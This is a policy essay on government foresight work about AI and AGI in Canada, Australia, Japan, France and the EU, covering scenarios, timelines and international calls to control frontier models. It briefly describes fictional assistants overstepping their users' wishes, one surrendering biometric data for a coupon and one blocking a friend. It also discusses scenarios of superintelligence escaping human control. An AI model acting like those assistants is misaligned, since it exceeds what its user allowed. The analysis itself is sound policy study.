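Staff at Policy Horizons Canada listed 35 events that could upset Canadian society for *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024). About 500 officials, foresight experts and other stakeholders scored each event from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact, and estimated when it could happen. The top-ranked disruption was that people could no longer tell what is true, partly because of AI-generated content. "Artificial Intelligence runs wild" ranked sixth. On average, respondents thought it could happen in six years, or around 2030, according to the broadcaster KION546.

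Policy Horizons defined the phrase, which suggests machines escaping human control, as AI that develops and spreads faster than society can keep up, while few people understand where it is in use. Much of this was arguably true by late 2026. Respondents put it among the ten most likely disruptions but not among the ten with the highest impact, which included a world war and a civil war in the United States. That was a sensible answer to the question as worded, but it does not show what they thought of human-level AI, because none of the 35 items described it.

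The unit also picked eight disruptions that it thought respondents had underrated. It explained that people sometimes consider a high-impact event improbable because it is too hard to imagine. This reasoning could well apply to human-level AI, but the unit chose all eight from the same list of 35.

Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2025) offered ten insights into developments that might be "beyond the horizon". None was about AGI; they covered subjects such as online advertising, biased decisions, children's data and small models that run on phones. The report did suggest that giving AI a body might be a path to more advanced systems. It mentioned the idea of AI as an extinction-level threat only as something that could reduce public trust in AI and thereby slow its adoption.

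Some of this was out of date on publication. In February 2025 the analysts still described GPT-4 Turbo as the most powerful general-purpose AI, though it dated from 2023 and OpenAI had since released models that reason at length before answering. A follow-up from Policy Horizons Canada, *AI agents could act as a personal assistant with minimal guidance* (2025), placed agents that carry out multi-step tasks around the clock "in the future". Software developers were using such agents routinely by late 2026. Policy Horizons Canada (2025) also considered better AI reasoning and warned that valid arguments from false premises could still mislead people. This warning is less dated, since it would apply to a system of any ability.

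The 2026 paper combines the unit's insights into four scenarios. In the first, AI monitors people almost everywhere. In the second, people rely on AI agents as advisers, friends and lovers. In the third, institutions rush to use unreliable systems. The fourth is about work. The scenarios do not include AGI, superintelligence or AI that improves itself.

In these futures, AI agents help to run organisations by managing teams, assigning tasks and dealing with clients. But most jobs are "not entirely automated", and the AI often fails. One company lays off staff before introducing a new system, then asks them to come back. Elsewhere, an employee with a graduate degree stays up until midnight checking hundreds of the AI's decisions. Policy Horizons argues that if a person has to review the output, the AI is only as fast as its reviewer. That is a good reason to doubt large productivity gains,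 but only while human judgement remains better than the AI's and no software can do the checking.

Two of the comic strips come close to describing AI that pursues goals in unwanted ways. In one, an assistant told to find a pizza coupon hands over the user's biometric data to get it. In the other, an assistant hears its owner complain about a friend and blocks the friend. These are everyday examples of the kind of failure that Charlton described in Sydney, but Policy Horizons does not consider what would happen if the assistants were much more capable.

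### The workshop on superintelligence

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives discussed more extreme futures at a one-day workshop in Ottawa. The Privy Council Office held it with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Policy Horizons staff led two of the discussion groups, so the unit knew about these futures well before it published scenarios that left them out.

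In *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), CIGI researchers Cass-Beggs and da Mota conclude that governments must prepare for a full range of outcomes, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. They also write that it could take as little as one or two years. These cautious expectations are the researchers' own, and the report does not necessarily reflect the views of the participants or their organisations.

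To build their scenarios, Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined five rates of progress with two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers. Of the 30 resulting futures, they chose five:

- AI progress stalls.
- AI comes close to human level and stays mostly under control.
- Two or more developers control superintelligences.
- One developer controls a superintelligence.
- Nobody can control superintelligence.

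Superintelligence appears in three of the five scenarios, but this does not imply a 60% chance. The paper favours extreme futures because governments tend to neglect them. It considers it highly unlikely that people could control a superintelligence, but includes two scenarios in which they do because some companies and policymakers are counting on that outcome.

The five scenarios also leave out futures in which AI reaches human level and stays there for a while, which is a more questionable choice. Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect AGI to lead to superintelligence almost at once, because a developer could run many copies at high speed. But a thousand copies of a good lawyer can do the work of a thousand lawyers without any being better than the best human lawyer. A few years of human-level AI might matter more to a finance or labour ministry than any of the five scenarios, since wages and tax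 revenue could change completely in that time.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible for governments to have no plan. A once-in-a-century flood also has about a 5% chance of occurring in any five-year period, and Canadian governments map floodplains with such floods in mind. But engineers know roughly what a flood wall has to withstand, and nobody knows nearly as much about preparing for superintelligence. The argument is therefore stronger for research and emergency planning than for any particular expensive measure.

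### A world just short of AGI

The scenario "Precarious Precipice" covers ordinary government in the most detail. In it, AI improves until 2030 at about the pace of 2022–2026. It outperforms people at a growing share of computer work but still lacks a few abilities that AGI would need. AI speeds up AI research, while the remaining problems get harder. People can mostly control their AI systems.

Cheap models then spread around the world, and countries with plenty of chips, energy and skilled people adopt them fastest. Their firms overtake competitors and buy up companies in other industries. Many people in the most exposed occupations lose their jobs. Some countries, anxious not to fall behind, put unreliable AI in charge of critical infrastructure and cause local catastrophes.

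In the Policy Horizons scenarios, employees are miserable because the AI keeps making mistakes. AI that works well can cause a different problem. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that as organisations hand over more decisions to AI, people may matter less to the economy and to politics, and so lose their influence.

Economic growth is nevertheless very high, and calls are growing to keep the existing systems but prevent AGI. Governments would have to decide which decisions AI should never make and how to keep the gap between fast and slow adopters from causing conflict. They would also need a way to monitor AI research and, if necessary, stop it. A country that limited automation on its own could lose out to others that did not, so the authors think such limits would need international agreement.

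Parts of this future arrived early:

| Assumption for 2030 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents complete coding tasks that take an expert hours or days | Already true |
| AI greatly speeds up AI research | Probably true at the leading companies, judging by METR's estimate for Anthropic |
| Millions of humanoid robots work in factories | Far off; makers shipped perhaps 10,000–20,000 in 2025 |
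| Progress towards AGI has met a bottleneck | Not apparent; the median Metaculus date for weakly general AI is September 2027 |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota did not offer the scenario as a forecast. Still, an official who planned to wait until 2030 to address it would be too late, because questions about automated decisions and AI research already apply. The robots in the scenario are a useful reminder that AI can advance faster in office work than in factories.

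The scenario in which AI stalls has become outdated even faster. One table describes AI in 2030 as similar to AI in 2025, while the text compares it with AI in 2026. AI has improved so much since the workshop that only the second version could still come true.

### Foresight in Australia and the EU

Australian public bodies began considering the future of AI before most current forecasts were published. In 2022 CSIRO listed growing autonomy among seven trends it expected to shape the next two decades. In early 2023 Husic, then industry minister, asked the country's science council about the opportunities and risks of large language models over two, five and ten years.

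In October 2023 Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published a long-term briefing on how AI might affect the trustworthiness of public services. The briefing treated government agencies mainly as users of AI, much as the National AI Plan later treated businesses. Australia's intelligence agencies may have studied more extreme futures, but their assessments are normally secret.

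The European Commission's *2025 Strategic Foresight Report* describes the EU that officials would like to see in 2040, which is a goal rather than a scenario or a forecast. In that year, ten years after the median Metaculus date for general AI, Europeans would have "quality jobs" and "rewarding work". The report also treats technology as a source of dependence, noting that three American companies control about 70% of the EU's cloud infrastructure. According to CADE's *The EU’s 2025 Strategic Foresight Report*, the Commission thought frontier AI was advancing faster than any previous technology.

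The Commission called the 2025 report transitional and promised to use the full range of foresight methods from 2026. Some of the report's material came from ESPAS, a network through which the EU institutions share foresight work. In 2024, ESPAS had published its own study of global trends to 2040.

Other EU work is mostly about present-day systems and their adoption. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, published an outlook on generative AI in June 2025. The European Commission's article *How is generative AI impacting our economy, society and policy?* recommended teaching critical thinking and media literacy to counter disinformation. In May 2026 the EU's Publications Office issued *The futures of artificial intelligence*, which has three scenarios for European research and innovation. Its priorities include acting under uncertainty, but also "strengthening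 competitiveness through adoption", which again frames AI as a digital-economy issue.

The European Parliament's research service discussed AGI as early as 2018, in the essay collection *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* The computer scientist Peter Bentley dismissed runaway superintelligence as a myth, while the mathematician Olle Häggström thought the risk deserved serious attention. By publishing both, the service could raise the subject without committing Parliament to a view.

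### Did any of this reach official policy?

The European Commission says that foresight is embedded in its policymaking, and the overlap between its 2025 foresight report and its AI policy gives this some support. heise online's *Resilience 2.0* reports that the foresight report called for work on the most advanced European AI models a day before von der Leyen argued for European AI in her State of the Union address. But she had promoted gigafactories since February, and the Commission acknowledges that the report built on recent strategies, so in this case policy probably influenced the foresight more than the reverse.

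Canada's strategy, *AI for All*, argues that low trust is holding back the use of AI. Policy Horizons had warned of this 16 months earlier, but many pollsters and businesses had too, so the resemblance is weak evidence that it influenced the strategy. The Ottawa workshop's main recommendation does not appear in the strategy in any recognisable form. The strategy's promise to protect Canadians from cyber threats by "advanced AI systems" does match a concern raised at the workshop, but by June 2026 security officials had little need of a scenario to learn about that danger.

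The workshop has had a clearer effect on public debate. An August 2026 policy paper by the Network for Strategic Analysis (2026) cites it as concluding that governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota had included such systems as one possibility among several, so the policy paper made the scenario sound a little more like a forecast. The same paper reports that more than 30 MPs and senators from different parties have called superintelligence a national security priority.

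Foresight also costs so little that a government can ignore it. The Canadian government listed outside costs for the 2024 ranking of C$2,192 for survey software and C$8,464 for design, on top of staff time, in an answer to Parliament reproduced by openparliament.ca. It had not carried out a lessons-learned exercise, which might have shown whether departments used the results.

### Should foresight stay separate from policy?

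The 2024 ranking illustrates a good reason to keep foresight separate from government policy. No Canadian minister could have announced that the government was preparing for a civil war in the United States, but a foresight unit could include one in a survey because it stated in a disclaimer that the contents did not necessarily reflect the government's views. An official scenario about mass unemployment from AI would be almost as awkward. Britain's Government Office for Science takes the same precaution in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which opens with "This is not a statement of policy."

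The disclaimer also means that nobody has to respond to the scenarios. A labour ministry can read about millions of lost jobs, accept that this could happen and leave its retraining budget unchanged. Independence does not guarantee quick publication either. The British office developed an earlier set of scenarios in 2023 but did not publish it until April 2025.

*The geopolitics of AGI*, a paper by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, written with RAND Europe and several research institutes, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. It describes AGI's arrival as plausible between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. To give foresight work much more authority, the paper proposes that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen order an AGI preparedness report with the same standing as Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness,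 which she commissioned and used to set her economic agenda.

A report of that kind would be hard for the Commission to ignore. But the people writing it might be tempted to recommend whatever the president already wanted, such as more gigafactories, and a frank chapter on unemployment would be the easiest to soften.

Finland's government sends Parliament a report on the future once in each electoral term, and a permanent committee of MPs drafts a reply. Canada could adapt this practice by having departments state publicly which of their plans would fail in a scenario such as "Precarious Precipice". The department in charge of *AI for All* would then have to explain whether its target of 60% of businesses using AI by 2034 would still make sense in that scenario, without having to agree that the scenario was likely.

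## What would these governments do differently if they expected human-level AI soon?

A government that thought human-level AI likely by about 2031 would need some policies it could otherwise leave for a decade or more. The clearest examples are plans for sudden job losses and for a collapse in revenue from wage taxes, and the main AI strategies of Canada, Australia, Japan, France and the EU contain neither. The five have done more about access to foreign models and international rules, mostly since the summer of 2026.

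### Measures that depend on the date

A good test of what a government expects is a measure that takes money or political effort now and would bring little benefit for many years if progress were slow. Five measures fit this description fairly well:

| Measure | Closest public step in the five jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| A plan for sudden job losses | Retraining programmes; an EU Quality Jobs Act promised for the end of 2026 |
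| Taxes that depend less on wages | None for this reason |
| Agreed access to frontier models | Talks after the US order of June 2026 |
| An emergency plan for loss of control | The EU's power to withdraw a model; Australia's promise to consider AI in its crisis planning |
| A treaty limiting AI development | A joint call in September 2026 to explore an international institution |

Retraining helps people who lose a job while other employers are hiring, but not if AI can do the new job too. The European Commission wants its Quality Jobs Act to develop skills and "give workers a fair chance", which also assumes there will be enough work. A plan for sudden job losses would set out whom the state would pay, how much and for how long if, say, a tenth of office workers lost their jobs in a year. Governments can improvise such payments. In the spring of 2020, Canada's government took only weeks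 to start paying C$2,000 a month to people who had lost work in the pandemic. But the government expected most of those jobs to return and could borrow until they did.

The tax problem would last longer. Taxes on personal income and payrolls, including social contributions, raise roughly half of all tax revenue in Canada, France and Japan. If total wages fell by a fifth, these governments would lose about a tenth of their tax revenue. Taxes on higher company profits could make up for this, but much of the money that employers saved on wages might go to American AI companies. Canada might struggle to tax those companies' profits, since it dropped its tax on large digital companies in 2025 under US pressure.

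If human-level AI were near, these governments would need agreements that guaranteed them access to frontier models, including models that a company preferred to keep for itself. The safety institutes' agreements let them test some frontier models but don't oblige a laboratory to keep supplying a hospital or a ministry. Macron's talks about "trusted partners" came closer to guaranteeing access, but he was trying to get back models that had already been on sale.

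An emergency plan for loss of control would specify who could disconnect a data centre, which services had to keep running and whom to call abroad. Having such a plan is the weakest of the five tests because much of the work overlaps with planning for a large cyberattack, which a government should do anyway, and some of the results would be secret.

Signing a treaty to limit AI development would be the strongest evidence that a government expected human-level AI soon, because its country would give something up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a possible treaty in which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computation used in training, track AI chips to check compliance, and ban research that brought superintelligence closer. No such treaty exists. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention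 on AI, which the EU, Canada and Japan have signed, protects human rights and democracy but doesn't limit how capable AI may become. A low cap on training computation would stop the EU from training frontier models in its gigafactories, so a government that expected to sign such a treaty soon would hesitate to build them for that purpose.

### Three forecasts and the same plans

Another way to test a plan is to ask which parts of it would still work if a given forecast came true. An early forecast is Lifland and colleagues' 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. A middle one is the Metaculus median of November 2030, and a late one is 2047, from the 2023 survey of researchers.

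| Plan or target | Early: end of 2027 | Middle: November 2030 | Late: 2047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: up to 250,000 new jobs by 2031 | Loses its meaning | Doubtful; AI could soon do many of the new jobs | Keeps its meaning |
| Canada: public supercomputer in 2031 | Useful for running AI, too late to help develop it | The same | Keeps its meaning |
| Canada: 60% of businesses using AI by 2034 | Loses its meaning | Loses most of its meaning | Keeps its meaning |
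| EU budget, 2028–2034 | All seven years come afterwards | About three years before, four after | Unaffected |
| Australia's defence investment, 2026–2036 | Eight and a half of the ten years come afterwards | More than five and a half years come afterwards | Unaffected, but the submarines it helps to pay for would still be in service |

Canada's two targets would be poor measures of success if human-level AI arrived soon. The new jobs would be few compared with the existing office jobs that AI could do. The adoption target would be easy to meet, but firms that replaced their accountants with AI would count towards it.

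Only parts of the EU budget and Australia's defence plan would lose their purpose. The EU would still have to pay farmers and build railways, but a seven-year programme to teach office workers to use AI could be obsolete before it had trained most of them. Australia would still need ships, but it might need fewer desk staff.

These results assume that AI changes work as soon as it can do the work, but firms first have to test a system, reorganise around it and settle who is liable for its mistakes. If the large effects come three years after the AI does, the early forecast puts them at the end of 2030, still before the 2031 targets fall due. The middle forecast puts them in late 2033, so only the 2034 target would be at risk. Shifting the effects by three years either way changes the result about as much as choosing a different forecaster, so a planner would need to state assumptions about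 both when the AI arrives and how fast it spreads.

### The case that Europe is underprepared

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), the research behind the proposed AGI preparedness report, makes the most detailed argument that Europe is not ready for AGI. It reviews about 300 sources and examines whether European governments can follow progress in frontier AI, whether Europe has anything to bargain with, and whether its strategies are coherent and properly funded.

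European AI models were 6 to 12 months behind the best, Europe hosted about 5% of the world's AI computing power, and EU start-ups received around 6% of global investment in AI start-ups. Von der Leyen wanted to raise €200 billion through InvestAI, but only about €7 billion of that was new public money. Responsibility for AI was split among several Commission departments and the member states, and any single state could block decisions on tax.

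They also report that approval for a new data centre in Europe takes about 48 months on average. At that pace, a company that applied in December 2026 would get its permit in December 2030, a month after the median Metaculus forecast for general AI.

Most of these figures measure Europe's ability to compete in building AGI, not its preparedness for it. A country with no AI laboratory could have an excellent plan for mass unemployment, while the United States, which hosts the leading laboratories, does not obviously have one. On jobs, taxes and contingency plans, Negele and colleagues list questions for the preparedness report to answer instead of making recommendations. They defend this by saying that Europe may get only a few chances to act and that a mistake costing hundreds of billions of euros would be hard to undo.

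They want a small team to write the report within six months, to be free to reach uncomfortable conclusions, and to name who should carry out each action. The Commission did not include such a report among the AI initiatives announced with von der Leyen's address in September 2026. Even if von der Leyen ordered one, member states might not act on it. A year after Draghi delivered his 383 recommendations on competitiveness, the EU had fully implemented 43 of them.

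One of the smaller suggestions is for the EU to consider speeding up its decisions when AI passes certain milestones, such as working alone on tasks that take a month, or when there is evidence of widespread disruption to jobs. This may be the most useful suggestion, because ministers who disagreed about whether AGI would arrive in 2030 or 2045 could still agree on what to do if either of these things happened.

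### What middle powers could do together

Canada, Australia, Japan and France are often called middle powers, meaning states with influence but no leading AI laboratory. Several research groups think these countries should cooperate, but the groups disagree about the purpose.

The most ambitious idea is to build advanced AI together. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* cites the European physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Airbus, which European governments created in 1970, did become a serious rival to Boeing, but it took more than 30 years to deliver more aircraft in a year than the American company. AI models take much less time to develop than airliners, but the partners would still have to agree on money, sites and ownership, so a joint laboratory seems much better suited to the late forecast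 than to the early one.

Other researchers want middle powers to limit their dependence without trying to make everything themselves. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that relying on American or Chinese AI would expose middle powers' economies and political systems to decisions made elsewhere, but rejects self-sufficiency as unrealistic. Chatham House suggests that a country with an industrial strength could become indispensable in one part of the AI supply chain. Japan already has such strengths in robots and chipmaking materials. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) expects AI to upend every country's industrial strategy, so a speciality chosen in 2026 could lose its value.

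Forethought, a research group, proposes that middle powers bargain much harder. They would keep supplying the United States with chips and chipmaking equipment in return for access to its frontier AI, and would threaten to sell to China instead if the United States refused. Later they might demand kill switches on American data centres. Forethought acknowledges that this is far outside what politicians would now consider.

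The threat would also be hard to believe. The Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips, but Negele and colleagues note that it depends on American technology, and that Europe depends on the United States for security, energy and cloud services. Washington could retaliate at once, and the EU would probably give in first. They think access to the EU's 440 million consumers is a more usable source of leverage, because AI companies need foreign customers to recover the cost of training. That leverage would be much weaker if a company came to earn more by using its best AI itself than by selling access to it.

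### The case for policies that suit any timeline

The opposing view is that governments should not plan around a particular date for human-level AI. The Centre for Future Generations, which also took part in the research on Europe and AGI, looked for policies that would work in five futures, from a plateau in AI progress to a "takeoff" in which AI automates its own improvement. It found twenty such policies, and warns that relying heavily on one future leaves a country unprepared for the others. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) similarly argues that cooperation between middle powers would be worthwhile whether AI is adopted slowly, AGI arrives or an investment bubble collapses.

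There is a good case for including adoption and skills on such a list. Negele and colleagues cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that countries have often gained more from spreading a general-purpose technology through their economies than from inventing it. A reliable electricity grid and better cybersecurity would also be worth paying for, however capable AI becomes.

Supporters of this view can add that many of the forecasts that human-level AI will arrive soon come from companies that benefit from them. That is a reason to give less weight to the executives' dates, but not to those from Metaculus or the 2023 survey.

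A better argument is that planning around the wrong date for human-level AI could do harm. Japan's government spent more than ¥50 billion on its Fifth Generation project, which from 1982 tried to build specialised computers for AI, but ordinary machines soon overtook them. A country that cut medical training in 2027 because it expected AI to replace doctors could be short of doctors for a decade.

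Negele and colleagues argue that preparing for fast progress builds capacity that stays useful if progress is slow, while preparing for slow progress leaves Europe "dangerously exposed" if it is fast. Expertise and emergency planning do stay useful, but a data centre full of chips loses most of its value within several years whether or not AGI arrives. They partly concede this when they warn that spending on data centres and energy could prove wasteful.

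Both sides therefore have reason to accept measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as a draft law on emergency income support, a study of how revenue would hold up if wages fell, or an exercise simulating an AI system that nobody can shut down. A few officials could do each of these in a year. Fear of a costly mistake can explain why no government has rebuilt its tax system around AGI, but not why these strategies also leave out the cheap preparations. Either low expectations of AGI or a reluctance to alarm voters would explain that.

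Adoption can also make a country more dependent on foreign models. If Canada raised business use of AI from 12% to its 60% target and most firms used American models, an order like the one in June 2026 could affect five times as many firms. Each would probably suffer more, because by then it might have no staff left who could do the work without AI. In 2026, von der Leyen took the position that Europe need not develop the frontier itself, which Soares and Jahangir call a major shift from the year before.

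Governments could reduce the risk of dependence without discouraging adoption. A firm that can switch between several suppliers is much safer than one that has built everything around a single model, and a government could require public bodies to keep a tested backup, such as an open model they have already downloaded. The backup would be somewhat worse, and many of the best open models are Chinese, which raises other concerns. Without such a requirement, adoption doesn't suit every AI timeline equally well, because dependence is most dangerous in the futures where AI is most capable.

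### Answers to the calls for a slower pace

In 2026, employees of AI companies asked governments to prepare for faster AI progress than most strategies assumed. On 28 July, more than 1,100 of them signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* to ask the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The five governments had no particular need to reply because the letter was addressed to the US government.

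These governments reacted more to Amodei's essay of 12 September. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted outside evaluators and an exemption from competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety. Constantin adds that he did not mention that much of this had been law in the EU since August 2025. The EU's first response relied on its existing powers. According to The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*, the EU told companies that they must prove they comply with its safety rules to operate there.

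Von der Leyen then went further than the other leaders by endorsing a slower pace in her State of the Union address. Members of the European Parliament were divided, and sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026).

Two international statements followed. Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September, and Macron announced the Paris Call on 9 November.

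| | September call for control | Paris Call, November | Main domestic step that autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Signed | Signed | No new rules for frontier models |
| Australia | Signed | Not among the first signatories | Announced duties for frontier companies |
| Japan | Not among the first signatories | Not among the first signatories | Outlined duties for high-performance AI |
| France | Not among the first signatories | Host and signatory | Relied on EU law |
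| EU | Commission president signed | Not among the first signatories | Planned a meeting with frontier laboratories |

Both statements remained open to new signatures, so a missing signature is weak evidence of opposition. Japan's absence from both is still notable because the country started the Hiroshima AI Process, especially as the Japanese company Sakana AI signed the Paris Call.

The September signatories called for mandatory testing before release, shared reports of serious incidents, and work towards an institution that could verify compliance and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Despite their warnings, they did not ask anyone to slow down. The proposed institution is the closest any of the five has come to a treaty on development. It would apply to AI more powerful than today's, but the leaders agreed only to explore it. A capability threshold is also harder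 to enforce than a cap on computation, because inspectors can count chips before a training run starts but cannot measure a model's abilities until it has been at least partly trained.

The Paris Call is more detailed and more cheerful in tone. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) begins by describing AI and its adoption as "unprecedented drivers" of progress. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering misuse and the risks of growing autonomy, "including loss of control", and agree to publish the non-sensitive results. Ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral.

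According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, the companies that signed promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but did not agree on shared limits on risk, so each can still decide for itself when a model is too dangerous to continue with. The French safety group CeSIA said the agreement lacked enforcement power. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary joined the discussion.

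The EU has more power than the other four to influence the pace of AI development, since it can keep an unsafe model off a very large market. But the people calling for a slowdown worry most about AI that helps to build its successor, and a company can use such a model internally without selling it. The AI Act might delay the model's release in Europe while the company was already training the next generation in California.
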